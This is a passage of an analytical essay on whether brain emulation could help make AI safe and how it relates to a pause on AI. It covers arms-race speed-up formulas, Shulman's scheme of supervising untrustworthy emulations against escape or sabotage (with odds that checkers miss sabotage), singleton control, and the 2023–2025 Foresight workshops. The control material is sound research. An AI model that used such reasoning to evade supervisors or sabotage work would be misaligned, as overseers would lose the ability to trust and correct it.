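The part of the talk that matters most for a pause is a calculation about arms races. Developers in a race have a reason to skip safety work, and Salamon thought emulation could relieve the pressure. Her example was the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. Suppose the leading project gets emulations first, is L years ahead, and has enough hardware to run them k times as fast as a human brain. Before a rival catches up, each of its researchers has

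T = k × L

years to think. With a four-year lead and a thousandfold speed, that is 4,000 years. At a hundredfold speed it is 400, and a lead of only four months would still give 333 years at the higher speed.

This assumes that every step of the research speeds up, and some steps won't. A program that takes a day to run would keep a thousandfold emulation waiting for almost three years, and so would a biological human who took a day to approve something. Let f be the share of the work, measured in ordinary human time, that cannot go any faster. The lead is then worth

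T = L / (f + (1 − f)/k)

years of ordinary research. If f is 1 per cent, four years at a thousandfold speed is worth about 364 years. If f is 10 per cent, it is worth about 40. So the size of the benefit depends mostly on whether making AI safe is a matter of theory, as Salamon seems to have hoped, or of training systems and seeing what they do. Forty years would still be a great deal better than four.

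Running emulations at high speed also requires plenty of spare hardware, as Salamon said. In many runs of Sandberg's later model, the first emulation arrives when computers can barely run it, so a four-year lead would provide only four years of thinking time. Theft could also erase the lead. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project helped shorten the American lead, and because an emulation is a file, a rival who stole it could catch up within hours.

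Speed may not be the best thing to want, either. In a later LessWrong thread, a commenter asked whether a thousand people working for a million years wouldn't get much further in mathematics and computer science than a hundred million people working for ten, though both come to a billion person-years. Someone else called it a toss-up, because a small group can become fixed in its thinking and dismiss the approach that would have worked, while one person among a hundred million may happen to start in the right place.

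### Saved copies and repeated tests

A project could also test emulations in a way that nobody can test a person. Technicians could start a saved copy, watch how it handles a situation, then restart it with no memory of the first trial and change something. Salamon suggested placing emulations whose reactions were known this well in very careful roles within a larger system. She showed a drawing of the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates behave because a guard might be watching, and admitted that the picture was dystopian. But such an institution might be predictable even though its individual members were not.

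In *The Impact of Running People on Computers*, Jeff Kaufman (2013) described other uses for a saved state, crediting most of the ideas to Shulman. A project could save someone at their intellectual best and run that copy for an hour on each new problem. It could assure some copies that a hypothesis is true and others that it is false, so that each could pursue the idea without being distracted by doubt. It could also run controlled trials with copies of the same person in the treatment and control groups, which should remove a lot of the noise from research on education or productivity. Kaufman thought emulation was "a long way off" and did not propose slowing anything down, but his post helps explain why emulated researchers might achieve more than the same people in biological form, even at ordinary speed.

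Repeated testing is less reassuring when there are many copies. If someone refuses a bribe in 1,000 independent trials, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the person would accept fewer than 3 times in 1,000. If a million copies faced the same bribe, as many as 3,000 might still accept. The trials also cover only the situations that the testers thought of. And a copy that has worked for a subjective century is no longer quite the person they tested, so the project would have to keep returning people to their saved states, erasing whatever they had learned since.

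Salamon said that moral objections might prevent all this, and they probably would in a country where emulations had rights. She still thought emulation would help, because people who expect to live indefinitely may take fewer risks, and people who have already lived through one radical change in technology may take the next one more seriously.

### Who holds back the rivals

Salamon's talk described no restraint on rival projects, so the leading project could be careful only while it stayed ahead. It would be delaying only itself, which falls well short of a moratorium. Salamon also had to assume that the leading project would want to use its lead to work on safety, but a company with impatient investors might use four thousand years of thinking to make money instead.

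Others on the same side of the argument imagined emulated people forcing everyone to halt AI development. Shulman's 2010 paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that selection would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could override human values, but its internal coordination might also help to solve global coordination problems, and a race to build AI is one such problem. One LessWrong commenter suggested that emulations might enable a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single power with no rivals, which would control the pace of AI development worldwide and take billions of subjective years to design a safe AI. Even at a millionfold speed, each billion subjective years would take a thousand calendar years, and the singleton would have to hold power throughout.

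This reverses the order in the joint argument, where a halt gives scientists time to finish emulation. Here emulation comes first, and the emulations then impose the halt. The politics are easier at first, because nobody has to persuade governments to stop AI research while it is making money, but much worse later, because whoever can enforce the halt could also do almost anything else.

Hanson doubted that groups of copies would have such a large effect, because they would still have to choose between cooperating closely and specialising. A forum commenter answered that a clan of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann could send one copy into each field for a few subjective months and then outdo the specialists everywhere. Someone else replied that von Neumann was very clever but would not have been the best at every job. If Hanson is right, no single clan could stop the others, and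 emulations might race one another to build AI much as people do now.

### Putting untrustworthy emulations to work

The proposals described so far assume that emulations would be faithful copies of carefully chosen people. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, considered what might happen if productive emulations came before faithful ones. The first emulations might loosely resemble "brain-damaged amnesiacs" that engineers have altered, often in novel ways, until they perform well. A business or state that waited for better emulations would risk losing an enormous advantage to a competitor that didn't wait. The longer better emulations took to develop, the more likely it would be that someone would use the flawed ones widely.

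Shulman proposed shortening the wait by having the untrustworthy emulations help develop trustworthy ones. On hardware a hundred times faster than a brain, trusted emulations could do the work of a human development team about a hundred times as fast. Untrusted ones would be slower, because humans would have to supervise them to prevent escape or sabotage, but Shulman argued the speed-up could still be large.

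Suppose a task takes a human 100 hours. An emulation does it in one hour, and a human then spends ten hours checking the result. The task now takes 11 hours, so the work goes about nine times as fast as it would with a human alone. If people would need nine years to develop trustworthy emulations, supervised emulations could do it in about one. A project with a two-year lead could then wait for the trustworthy emulations and still be ahead. Because checking takes ten of the 11 hours, making the emulations faster would hardly help, while halving the checking time would nearly double the overall speed.

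But quick checks might miss flaws. Suppose the new design has 50 parts, and each has a 1 per cent chance of containing sabotage that the supervisors overlook. The chance that they would miss at least one is about 40 per cent. The supervisors would also need to recognise a flaw in a mind, at a stage when nobody would yet know how to make a trustworthy one. A mistake in software that lines up brain images is probably much easier to spot than a slight change in someone's loyalties, so the method seems best suited to the routine parts of the job.

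Shulman's abstract gives no date for emulation, and the only enforcers it mentions are the humans who supervise the work. A moratorium that covered poor emulations as well as de novo AI would remove most of the pressure that worried him, since a project without competitors could wait. His scheme is more useful if there is no such moratorium, or if one seems likely to fail before the good emulations are ready.

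### Whether to push for emulation

Salamon was least certain whether emulation could come before de novo AI. She thought that hardware was hard to influence and that computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, so more research funding might help there. But progress in hardware, brain imaging or neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI, a problem Bostrom later stressed. She concluded only that accelerating emulation was worth investigating.

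LessWrong users had already argued about this in 2010, after a contributor presented emulation as a safeguard in case nobody managed to build "Friendly AI", the forum's term for an AI that can be relied on to protect human values. The contributor thought copying a brain was the simpler task, and that it would be safer even if the two were equally hard. The contributor compared a world that switches on an AI its best scientists believe is Friendly with one that emulates a thousand of its best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people. If the scientists were wrong about the AI, there might be no second chance, whereas if a few of the thousand turned out to be sociopaths, the rest could stop them. The contributor also thought ordinary people would understand the danger of a power-hungry emulation more easily than that of a badly designed AI.

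Emulating a thousand people is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because emulations can copy themselves. A sociopath who doubled in number ten times would become 1,024 emulations, outnumbering the other 999 people if they made no copies. Somebody would have to control copying, and the contributor did not propose who. A commenter described a slower version of the same problem, in which emulations that alter themselves to grow faster replace those that keep their original values.

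Shulman replied in the comments that emulation would probably be the safer technology to have first. He said people at the institute and at the Future of Humanity Institute agreed, though further analysis might change their minds. But he disagreed about how to spend additional money. The theory needed for safe AI might take a long time however much funding arrived later, in which case he thought that work should come first. He allowed that the reverse could be true if institutions to regulate emulation needed decades to build political influence. He also noted that brain scanning and neuroscience might make powerful AI possible well before emulation, as Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, had suggested. Finally, he argued that a technology people can see coming will attract attention anyway, so early effort may do more good on dangers that are harder to foresee.

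One of the blunter commenters said that money spent on emulation would be wasted, because engineered AI would arrive long before it. That objection now looks close to decisive unless AI development is halted.

The institute discussed the question at a two-day workshop after its 2011 summit. The participants' best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology, though according to the workshop report, the organisers' method of gathering opinions had many shortcomings. The deciding reason was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence closer, and the participants thought that an earlier arrival probably meant a worse chance of surviving it. This is compatible with the 2009 poll. According to one account on the forum, everybody at the workshops wished that faithful emulations could come first, but they did not see how to get them without getting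 neuromorphic AI on the way.

One reader asked whether the same reasoning meant that humanity should not accelerate de novo AI either. The reply was that it did, and that two earlier publications had already recommended against accelerating it. Asking governments to ban de novo AI goes much further than declining to accelerate it. A ban would also change the workshop's calculation, because emulation research could no longer directly hasten de novo AI if nobody were allowed to build it. The timing argument would then rest on the worries that the ban misses neuromorphic AI and that emulated people later build AI themselves.

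### Wei Dai's case for delay

Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011) came closest in these years to proposing both a pause on AI and brain emulation first. Dai assumed that humanity would eventually want at least one Friendly superintelligence, because without one either an unfriendly mind would arise or civilisation would collapse. But people might not be clever enough to build one. Below some level of intelligence, the chance of building Friendly AI must be negligible. Humans seemed to Dai at best barely clever enough to build an unfriendly AI, and it would be a surprising coincidence if building a Friendly one required the same level of intelligence.

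Dai therefore wanted cleverer researchers first. One way was to produce many people of von Neumann's ability by cloning or embryo selection, and to reduce other risks until they grew up, "for example by attempting to delay all significant AI efforts". Another was to emulate human brains and then enhance the emulated minds. Dai thought human values were more likely to have at least some influence on the future if either strategy went wrong than if an attempt at de novo AI did.

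The delay matters more to this plan than its brief mention suggests. Dai also assumed that the risk of building an unfriendly AI by accident first rises and then falls as the builders become more intelligent. People who can't build any AI pose no such risk, and extremely intelligent people should see the danger and avoid it. But if humans have only just become able to build an unfriendly AI, making them slightly more intelligent would raise the risk before lowering it. Someone would have to delay AI during that period. With embryo selection the period would be long, because a child conceived on the programme's first day would need about twenty-five years to become a researcher.

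In the discussion that followed, one commenter limited the planning horizon to 100 years, arguing that emulation or enhancement would probably happen within that time without any special push. Another preferred 150. Dai did not say who should enforce the delay. The post's "we" refers to the institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and LessWrong. None of them could have enforced a delay, so presumably they would have relied on persuasion. A reply defending the post pointed out that it is hard to campaign against AI while trying to build one.

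One commenter expected critics to argue that a new generation of geniuses would come too late, because once people are clever enough to build unfriendly AI, economic, political and psychological forces will drive them to do it within a few decades. The defence was that Friendly AI would probably come too late as well, and that trying to build it could make matters worse by leaking ideas and encouraging rivals. Both sides may have been right, in which case almost everything depended on delaying AI, which nobody knew how to do. Another commenter noted that getting the geniuses to work on reducing AI risk is itself an alignment problem, and that they might decide to speed AI up.

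The thread also included Yudkowsky's earlier argument for working on AI first, from a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. He wrote that anyone who wanted enhanced humans to arrive first should work on enhancement, but "it would be difficult to convince me to slow down". He argued that if AI is much harder than enhancement, working on Friendly AI does no harm, because the enhanced humans will arrive first anyway. If AI is easier, as building a 747 is easier than inflating a bird to the same size, waiting could be fatal. Waiting helps only in a narrow range between the two. The reply was that this range may not be so narrow, because if unfriendly AI is about as hard as enhancement and Friendly AI is much harder, people who work on Friendly AI will probably fail and will take effort away from the approach that might have succeeded.

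Yudkowsky argues that waiting is fatal because other people keep building AI in the meantime. An enforced halt would remove that danger, and he and the institute have since begun calling for one.

### Emulations that evolve

In 2016 a LessWrong contributor returned to Salamon's worry that emulations would change, and described how they could start an intelligence explosion without understanding their own brains. They would use an evolutionary algorithm, making many copies of a brain, altering each one, keeping those that did best on tests of general intelligence, and repeating the process. Since nobody would know which alterations also changed a person's values, the result could be a superintelligence that started as a human but no longer had human values.

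The contributor saw two ways to limit the damage. Each improved generation could have a long time to work out how to make the next one without further corrupting its values. Or the emulations could stop early, when they were only somewhat cleverer than humans, and use their new ability to design Friendly AI. Either way, everyone able to modify emulations would have to show the same restraint. The contributor concluded that heavy regulation of emulation, or a monopoly on it, seemed safer than letting anyone use it, but did not propose a matching halt on de novo AI or specify who the regulator or monopolist would be.

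Ordinary humans would be too slow to make good inspectors. Suppose that testing a new mind takes ten subjective years. At a thousandfold speed, each generation takes less than four days and a hundred fit into a year. An emulated inspector running at the same speed would have ten subjective years to study each generation, so the contributor expected emulations to be good at this kind of monitoring. A government that wanted to enforce the rules would therefore need trustworthy emulations of its own, unless it could control the hardware.

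A monopoly might also choose better volunteers and staff. People who volunteer for a scan that destroys the brain may be unusually willing to take risks. Most alterations to a brain will do harm, so anyone making them must be comfortable with creating large numbers of psychologically broken copies. Neither group is likely to be especially cautious about preserving its values.

According to the contributor, Hanson thought brains were too fragile for such alterations to achieve much. The contributor replied that many people with brain damage still function, including some who have lost a whole hemisphere. These cases show that brains can survive large changes, but not that random changes will improve them.

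Despite all this, the contributor thought emulation was probably safer than de novo AI, and suggested funding better brain scanning but not models of neurons. Emulation needs both, but neuromorphic AI might gain much more from the models than from the scanning. Eckersley and Sandberg had also thought, though not strongly, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understood them might be safer, but their reason was that the first emulations would then be more numerous.

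A commenter gave the best reply in 2020. Before researchers could scan a complete human brain, they would spend decades collecting extremely expensive data from insects, monkeys and pieces of human brain, and they would surely use it for something. They could train machine-learning systems to imitate the recorded activity, much as language models learn to imitate text, without an accurate model of a neuron. The resulting AI would not be a copy of anyone, so it would have none of the safety that people expect from a copy, and it could arrive years or decades before the first emulation. The contributor admitted not having considered this. A moratorium would have to forbid training AI on brain data to prevent it, but low-fidelity emulation also depends on such training, and a regulator might find the two hard to tell apart.

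## The Foresight Institute workshops, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, the Foresight Institute held a yearly workshop where people who scan and model brains met AI safety researchers to discuss whether emulation could arrive soon enough to be useful. Their estimates of how long it would take ranged from five to fifty years. In their published reports, the organisers said they wanted emulation sooner but did not mention pausing AI.

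### The Carboncopies workshop of 2019

Carboncopies, a foundation that Koene started, had held an online workshop on the same subject in March 2019. Its announcement, *Whole Brain Emulation and AI Safety* (2019), asked how a fast link between a human brain and an AI would affect safety, whether an emulation could rapidly improve itself, which parts of emulation research might speed up dangerous AI, and what a merger of people and machines would look like. It said that people sometimes urge caution about emulation research because it might speed up AI, but that it was not clear how this would happen. It also asked how emulation research differed in this respect from the rest of neuroscience.

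Keith Wiley summarised the day in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019). Koene asked whether emulation would let humans keep pace with AI or make things worse, for instance by giving one malicious emulated person enormous power. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has started several organisations concerned with AI risk, doubted that humans could keep pace, since nobody could have done much to keep horses competitive with cars. The analogy fits emulations imperfectly because they can run faster on better computers, though the extra speed wouldn't change how the brain works. Tallinn also worried about emulations that weren't quite human. If giving up part of one's humanity brought some advantage, emulation might start its own runaway process.

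Sandberg and Koene concluded that emulation research wouldn't necessarily help AI much, because someone can copy how neurons work at a low level without understanding the algorithms they carry out, and AI engineers want the algorithms. Their conclusion is more hopeful than Bostrom's view or the best guess of the institute's 2011 workshop. A year later, the LessWrong commenter of 2020 found a gap in their argument, which is that engineers can train AI on brain recordings without understanding the algorithms.

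Ben Goertzel, who ran a series of conferences on artificial general intelligence, called emulation a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and preferred to engineer it. He was more immediately worried about existing AI, which he said people used mostly for selling, spying and killing. Nobody in Wiley's account proposed a halt. Sandberg was concerned that writing like Bostrom's might slow AI research. He wanted people to encounter the dangers of AI early, while the systems were still manageable.

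### Oxford, May 2023

Tallinn had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose March 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause. Two months later, Foresight held a two-day workshop near Oxford for about thirty researchers. Sandberg chaired it with Allison Duettmann, Foresight's president. The guests included Koene, Hanson, a researcher from OpenAI and Niccolò Zanichelli, who led the 2025 survey of the field. When inviting members of the effective altruism movement, Foresight said it hoped to introduce ideas such as differential technological progress into mainstream science.

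The organisers explained their reasoning in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). Earlier discussions had mostly assumed that emulation was a long way off and that AI might come at almost any time. Many people now expected AI sooner, so the organisers asked whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation enough to put "aligned software intelligence" into the world before or alongside dangerous AI. They thought the strategy was viable only on three conditions:

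- advanced AI is not about to arrive almost immediately;
- a concerted effort really could speed up emulation a lot;
- the effort does not create other risks or ethical problems.

A moratorium bears directly on the condition about AI's arrival. The organisers treated that date as something to forecast, whereas a moratorium would change it. Suppose emulation is E years away at the current pace, AI is A years away, and governments halt AI for H years. To get emulation first, researchers must speed up the work by a factor of at least

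r = E / (A + H)

At the workshop Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher, said she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. Sandberg's median date for emulation, 2064, was 41 years away. To finish before dangerous AI arrived, emulation researchers would have needed to work about eight times as fast without a halt, or 1.6 times as fast with a twenty-year halt. Money and better organisation might achieve the smaller speedup, but it is hard to see how they would achieve the larger one in a field with so many unsolved problems.

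Emulation could be useful even if it did not come first. Participants suggested that emulated people could supervise AI systems on a large scale, or provide the human feedback that developers use to train them. They also repeated the old worry that learning how human cognition works might speed up AI development. Thiergart pointed out that regulation and moral objections could slow the use of emulations for safety work, and she wanted researchers to consider keeping some technical findings confidential.

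### How soon, and at what cost

Robert McIntyre, the head of the brain-preservation company Nectome, made the boldest forecast. In *AGI Risks & WBE Opportunities* (2023), he argued that a human emulation might be possible within five years. Transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, have learned the structure of language from text, and McIntyre thought they could also learn the structure of brains from scans. The whole pipeline would be differentiable, so software could trace an error in the finished model back through every step and adjust each one to reduce it. Researchers would practise on simpler brains first. McIntyre thought scanning every synapse in a human brain would take a year and cost less than $100 million.

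That comes to about a tenth of a cent per neuron. The Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse's far smaller brain would cost at least twice McIntyre's figure, so McIntyre's price depends on a new way of imaging. Logan Collins of Washington University presented one possible method, swelling the tissue to spread out its details and then imaging it with the intense X-rays of a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator. He thought one well-designed beamline might image a human brain in about a year, though getting images sharp enough to trace neurons could take longer.

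Even if scanning were cheap, McIntyre's software would have too few examples to learn from. To learn how structure determines activity, it needs recordings of activity and maps of wiring from the same brains. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that such paired datasets are exceptionally rare, and that the maps often lack the molecular detail a model needs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo, reports expert timelines that put human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and these are mostly for running a brain for a few seconds.

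Other speakers doubted that a map of neurons and synapses would be enough to emulate a brain. Renaud Jolivet, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, said earlier talks had overlooked glial cells, the non-neuronal cells that he said make up 80 per cent of cortical cells. They contribute to the brain's computation and change their structure over time, but nobody has good computational models of them. Barry Bentley, a bioengineer, discussed signals that travel between neurons outside synapses. In recordings from whole worms, synapses directly connect only about 1 per cent of the pairs of neurons whose activity rises and falls together.

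Bentley's figure does not show that the other 99 per cent communicate outside synapses, because two neurons can fire together when a third drives both or when a chain of synapses links them. His molecular evidence is stronger. Most of the worm's receptors for chemical transmitters are on cells that have no synapse from the cells releasing those transmitters, so a wiring diagram does not show where many signals go. Zanichelli and colleagues still listed glia and slow chemical signalling among the open questions in 2025. If either turns out to be essential, an emulation project will need much more than McIntyre's scan, and a plan for a moratorium lasting until emulation succeeds will have to allow for that.

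In *The Economic Parity Challenge* (2023), Jacob Cannell, a technologist at the computing company Vast.ai, argued that emulation will be economically viable only if its total cost is no higher than that of artificial general intelligence. He divided the cost into scanning, imaging and running the emulation, and compared the cost of imaging with that of training an AI. Developers pay each of these two costs once and can spread it over many copies.

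The comparison makes sense, but running costs may matter more. The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. If imaging costs $1 billion and the owner runs 100 copies, each copy's share is $10 million. At the memo's lowest price, computing for one copy would cost that much in three weeks. A copy might run at up to five times human speed, which would bring the lowest price down to $4,000 per hour of thought. Few employers would pay that for a human-like worker if AI could do the job more cheaply. An enforced moratorium would remove the cheaper competitor, but emulations would still have to be worth more to companies than ordinary staff. A government that wanted emulations for alignment research could ignore Cannell's condition.

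Michael Andregg, who ran the computing company Fathom Radiant, was less worried about computing. He expected the requirements to fall over the next five to ten years, but said that people often overlook communication inside the brain, which makes the connections between processors a large part of the cost. Zanichelli and colleagues later came to a similar view, naming memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks. At the workshop, Zanichelli doubted that either a static map or recordings from brain implants could provide a detailed reconstruction of a human brain. Dalrymple presented his ten-year plan, and Hanson said the age of emulations could begin in the next century.

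### What participants voted to fund

After the talks, participants formed groups, drafted projects and voted on them. The winners received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

The first prize went to a proposed survey of ways to image neurons, synapses and the proteins in their membranes, which would help funders choose between scanning methods. The team wanted between $5,000 and $50,000 and four to six months, so the $3,000 prize was a real contribution, and they planned to spend it on a follow-up meeting to write the survey. The second prize went to a plan to find the simplest set of neurons that can hold a memory, emulate those neurons, check that the memory is still there, and move on to more complex systems. With a partner laboratory this would cost about $550,000, over 250 times the prize, which paid only for someone's time to write a full specification. Third place went to a plan to test many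 uses of brain-computer interfaces for AI safety in parallel and drop the ones that failed. Each experiment would cost up to $1 million, and the $1,000 prize was for a chart of what such interfaces can do.

Some of the losing projects bear more directly on the gap in McIntyre's plan. One group proposed deleting information from artificial neural networks to imitate the losses in a real brain scan, then trying to restore the networks' function. The researchers would still have the intact networks, so they could check exactly how well the restoration had worked. This is an inexpensive way to test recovery methods, although a method that works on artificial neurons may fail on real ones.

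Another group wanted about $10 million to film and record a mouse throughout its life, train a neural network to behave like it, and then scan its brain to check that the network and the brain were equivalent. Until the scan, the network is only a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary. A third group wanted to model glia and signalling outside synapses. It asked for $3 million for a preliminary attempt and expected a complete model to take fifty years, whereas McIntyre allowed five for a whole human emulation.

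The workshop's prizes totalled $6,000 for three projects. They were seed money for writing proposals, so the amount doesn't reflect how much the group valued the work, but it does show how far the workshop was from the concerted effort its organisers had in mind. Participants blamed this gap on funders who prefer short-term goals, universities that sideline risky work, and the Human Brain Project, a billion-dollar effort that they thought had damaged the field's credibility.

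### Berkeley, May 2024

A year later, Foresight held a workshop in Berkeley with about sixty people. The 2023 workshop had been entirely about emulation, but this one considered it alongside other neurotechnologies that might help with AI safety. The organisers said they were concerned with what could be ready soon enough if AI arrived early. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Naveen Rao, 2024) describes four pathways: high-fidelity emulation, low-fidelity emulation, brain-computer interfaces, and "prosocial" AI, which has human traits such as empathy built in. A group on human enhancement added gene editing.

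Rao's comparison lists the benefits, risks, costs and timelines that the groups proposed. Rao describes these as ballpark estimates that not everyone agreed on. Participants voted on the approaches before splitting into groups, but the comparison contains no scores for impact or feasibility.

| Approach | Estimated cost | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| High-fidelity human emulation | $2–4 billion | About 10 years of research; about 5 to build the first |
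| Low-fidelity human emulation | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
| Low-fidelity mouse emulation | $20 million or more | 4 years |
| Gene editing of embryos | $10–100 million | Under 5 years to a birth |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Over $1 billion | Over 5 years |
| Prosocial AI | $1 million for initial work | 3 years |

By these figures, prosocial AI is the cheapest and quickest, and high-fidelity emulation is the most expensive and slowest. The times are not directly comparable, because a baby born within five years would need another twenty-five to become a researcher, and three years of work on prosocial AI would yield a method that developers might not adopt.

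The emulation figures are also shaky. The low-fidelity group itself allowed up to twenty years for a comprehensive human model, nearly three times the figure in the table. The $4 billion for high-fidelity emulation works out to less than five cents a neuron, while recent zebrafish work costs about $100 a neuron. Zanichelli and Isaak Freeman, both from the high-fidelity group, helped write the 2025 survey, which put the cost of human emulation at more than $10 billion.

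The largest benefit participants attributed to high-fidelity emulation was that it "solves alignment", because a good enough copy of a human would be aligned with humans. This assumes that humans are reliably aligned with one another, which is doubtful once some of them are emulations that can run fast and copy themselves. In a talk on a related problem, Maria Avramidou of Oxford argued that a successful emulation would start with human values but that natural selection among copies could change them. She thought people could steer this process by shaping the emulations' environment, which would require somebody with authority over where and how emulations run.

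The main attraction of low-fidelity emulation was that it might arrive before advanced AI. Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist then at the Canadian institute Mila, thought researchers might be close to having enough data. He estimated that a million hours of neural recordings would correspond to about a trillion tokens, the units of text that language models train on. Participants also liked that engineers could easily modify such minds with existing machine-learning tools, though easy modification was part of what made Shulman's untrustworthy emulations dangerous. The group also listed several other risks, including unpredictable behaviour in unfamiliar situations, abuse of the data and possible suffering in the emulations.

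The high-fidelity group thought its approach was safer. Participants listed its risks, including technical difficulty and the chance that AI would arrive before high-fidelity emulation, within five to twenty years. A long pause in AI development would make that much less likely and remove much of the reason to settle for a low-fidelity copy. Rao reports no discussion of such a pause, even though people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part and Yudkowsky had called for an indefinite moratorium the year before. Rao writes that leaders should stop asking "if" AI will serve humanity's interests and ask "how". The closest the comparison comes to discussing regulation is a remark that prosocial AI might need governance or enforcement before developers adopted it consistently.

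### The 2025 workshop and the unfinished roadmap

By 2025, when the workshop moved to San Francisco, Foresight was spending much more on the field. *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025) advertised $5 million a year in grants for neurotechnology that could make AI safer, seven fellowships a year and a $1 million prize for low-fidelity emulation. Foresight had announced the prize in 2024 for emulating a mouse brain. Low-fidelity emulation, which had lost the vote in 2023, now had a larger reward than any of that year's winners. At $5 million a year, Foresight would still need at least 400 years to fund high-fidelity human emulation at the cost estimated in Berkeley.

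The stated purpose had changed too. In 2023 the organisers hoped to create emulated people in time to reduce the danger from AI. In 2025 they hoped neurotechnology would help humans "collaborate or compete with AI systems", or offer insights into building more human-like AI. Bostrom and the participants in the 2011 workshop had counted brain-inspired AI as a danger of emulation research, but the 2025 organisers counted it as a benefit. Foresight may have been thinking of prosocial traits more than capability, but a discovery about how the brain learns could contribute to either. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop 2025* (2025) aims to offer strategies for "a world shaped by advancing AI", which assumes that AI will keep advancing.

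Foresight had also promised a new roadmap. Carboncopies (2019) was already planning one with the Future of Humanity Institute, because so much had changed since 2008. Participants in the 2023 workshop broadly agreed that a new roadmap would be useful, outlined its chapters and aimed to publish it at the 2024 meeting. In Berkeley a working group that included Sandberg, Koene and Thiergart estimated that it needed a few more months. The group wanted two people in charge to make sure it got finished, and worried that a roadmap might commit the field to one approach too early. In June 2026 the update group's website, hosted by Carboncopies, still described the work as under way and listed no draft or published sections.

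The 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues covers part of what the roadmap was meant to cover. They recommend collecting very detailed data on worms, fish and flies to find out which biological details matter, while engineers develop cheaper methods for mammals. The 2023 runner-up proposed something similar with simple sets of neurons. The roadmap group had also planned an appendix on uses of emulation in AI safety, but the survey covers only technical matters, so it does not address the organisers' third condition, that speeding up emulation should not create new dangers.

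## David Dalrymple's plan for human emulation within ten years

In a ten-minute talk at Foresight's 2023 workshop, David Dalrymple described how scientists might emulate a human brain soon enough to matter if advanced AI was ten years away. He had studied biophysics at Harvard and led a project on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, with personal grants from Larry Page of Google and Peter Thiel of PayPal. In *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines*, Dalrymple (2023) discussed the methods he thought would fail, then those he thought might work.

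The ten years in the title refer to AI. Dalrymple said that this was the first concrete plan he had seen that might achieve human emulation "before 2040, maybe even faster, given unlimited funding". Later in 2023 he discussed the plan on LessWrong with Sandberg, Thiergart and the forum user jacobjacob, who published the conversation as *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023). In it, jacobjacob estimated that the plan would need about $500 billion and 15 years.

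### What a scan has to capture

Dalrymple started from a standard argument for ignoring most of what is in the brain. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still. In that time a chemical can cross the gap at a synapse but not travel much farther, so everything else that matters must be electrical. Electrical signals depend on voltage differences, which in brain tissue exist only across membranes. A scan therefore needs to capture the synapses and cell membranes but can leave out gene regulation and most of the machinery inside the cell.

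Dalrymple thought emulation would require more than the shapes and connections of the membranes, which many people conclude are enough. Proteins embedded in the membrane turn incoming transmitters into electrical signals and then shape those signals. He expected at least dozens of these proteins to differ in ways that matter, so a scan would have to show the density of each kind across the whole neuron. Writing as davidad on LessWrong, he had made a similar point about his worm project, comparing a connectome to a circuit diagram with the component symbols removed.

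Standard electron microscopy shows where cell membranes are but not which proteins are in them, because technicians stain the lipids, the fatty molecules that make up most of a membrane. Dalrymple thought that neural dust, tiny implants that send readings out of a living brain by ultrasound, would not work on its own.

Dalrymple preferred expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue, as Collins's method does. In his calculations, the tissue expands by a factor of 11 in each direction, so details 27 nanometres across grow to about 300 nanometres, roughly the finest detail visible light can resolve. Fluorescent labels can then mark particular receptors, the membrane proteins that respond to neurotransmitters.

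A microscope can tell only a limited number of colours apart, so labelling dozens of proteins requires a barcode. In serial barcoding, technicians label a few proteins, take images, wash the labels out and repeat with the next few. Four colours and ten rounds would cover 40 proteins, if the tissue survived that much washing. In parallel barcoding, chemists join several dyes into one multicoloured label. Six dyes, each present or absent, give 63 combinations. Dalrymple called chemistry his weakness and was not sure this would work. Where receptors are crowded, labels could also be too close together for the microscope to separate, and their colours would merge.

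Barcodes can also help with tracing axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Axons are thin and easy to lose between images, but if each neuron has its own mix of colours, software can match the pieces on either side of a gap. The chemistry is easier than for barcoding receptors, because separate dyes can float freely inside a cell, whereas a receptor is so small that all its dyes must be part of one molecule.

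### From a dead brain to a working model

Dalrymple wanted to study human brain slices and organoids (small clumps of brain tissue grown from human cells in a lab) to learn how the tissue's structure determines its activity. An organoid can be thin enough to see through, so researchers can film its neurons firing, then cut it up, scan it and check whether a model built from the scan reproduces the activity they filmed.

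In symbols, the model is a set of equations

dx/dt = f(x, θ), with θ = h(s)

where x is the electrical state of the tissue, s is the scan, and θ stands for the unknown numbers that set how each part behaves. Machine learning has to find h, the rule that turns a scan into those numbers. With an organoid, researchers have both the scan and the recorded activity, so they can fit h and test it. With a dead human brain they have only the scan, and must trust the rule they learned from smaller samples.

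Once the method worked, automated machines would slice a whole brain and distribute the pieces to a very large number of microscopes working in parallel.

One weakness of organoids, jacobjacob pointed out, is that they don't do anything in particular. Someone who emulated a worm could check whether the emulation remembered where the worm had learned to forage, but an organoid only produces patterns of firing. Thiergart suggested engineering organoids to be easier to scan, for instance by making their synapses fluoresce. Dalrymple was wary of this because he wanted to use organoids to test scanning for ordinary human brains, which won't have been engineered.

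### What might stop it

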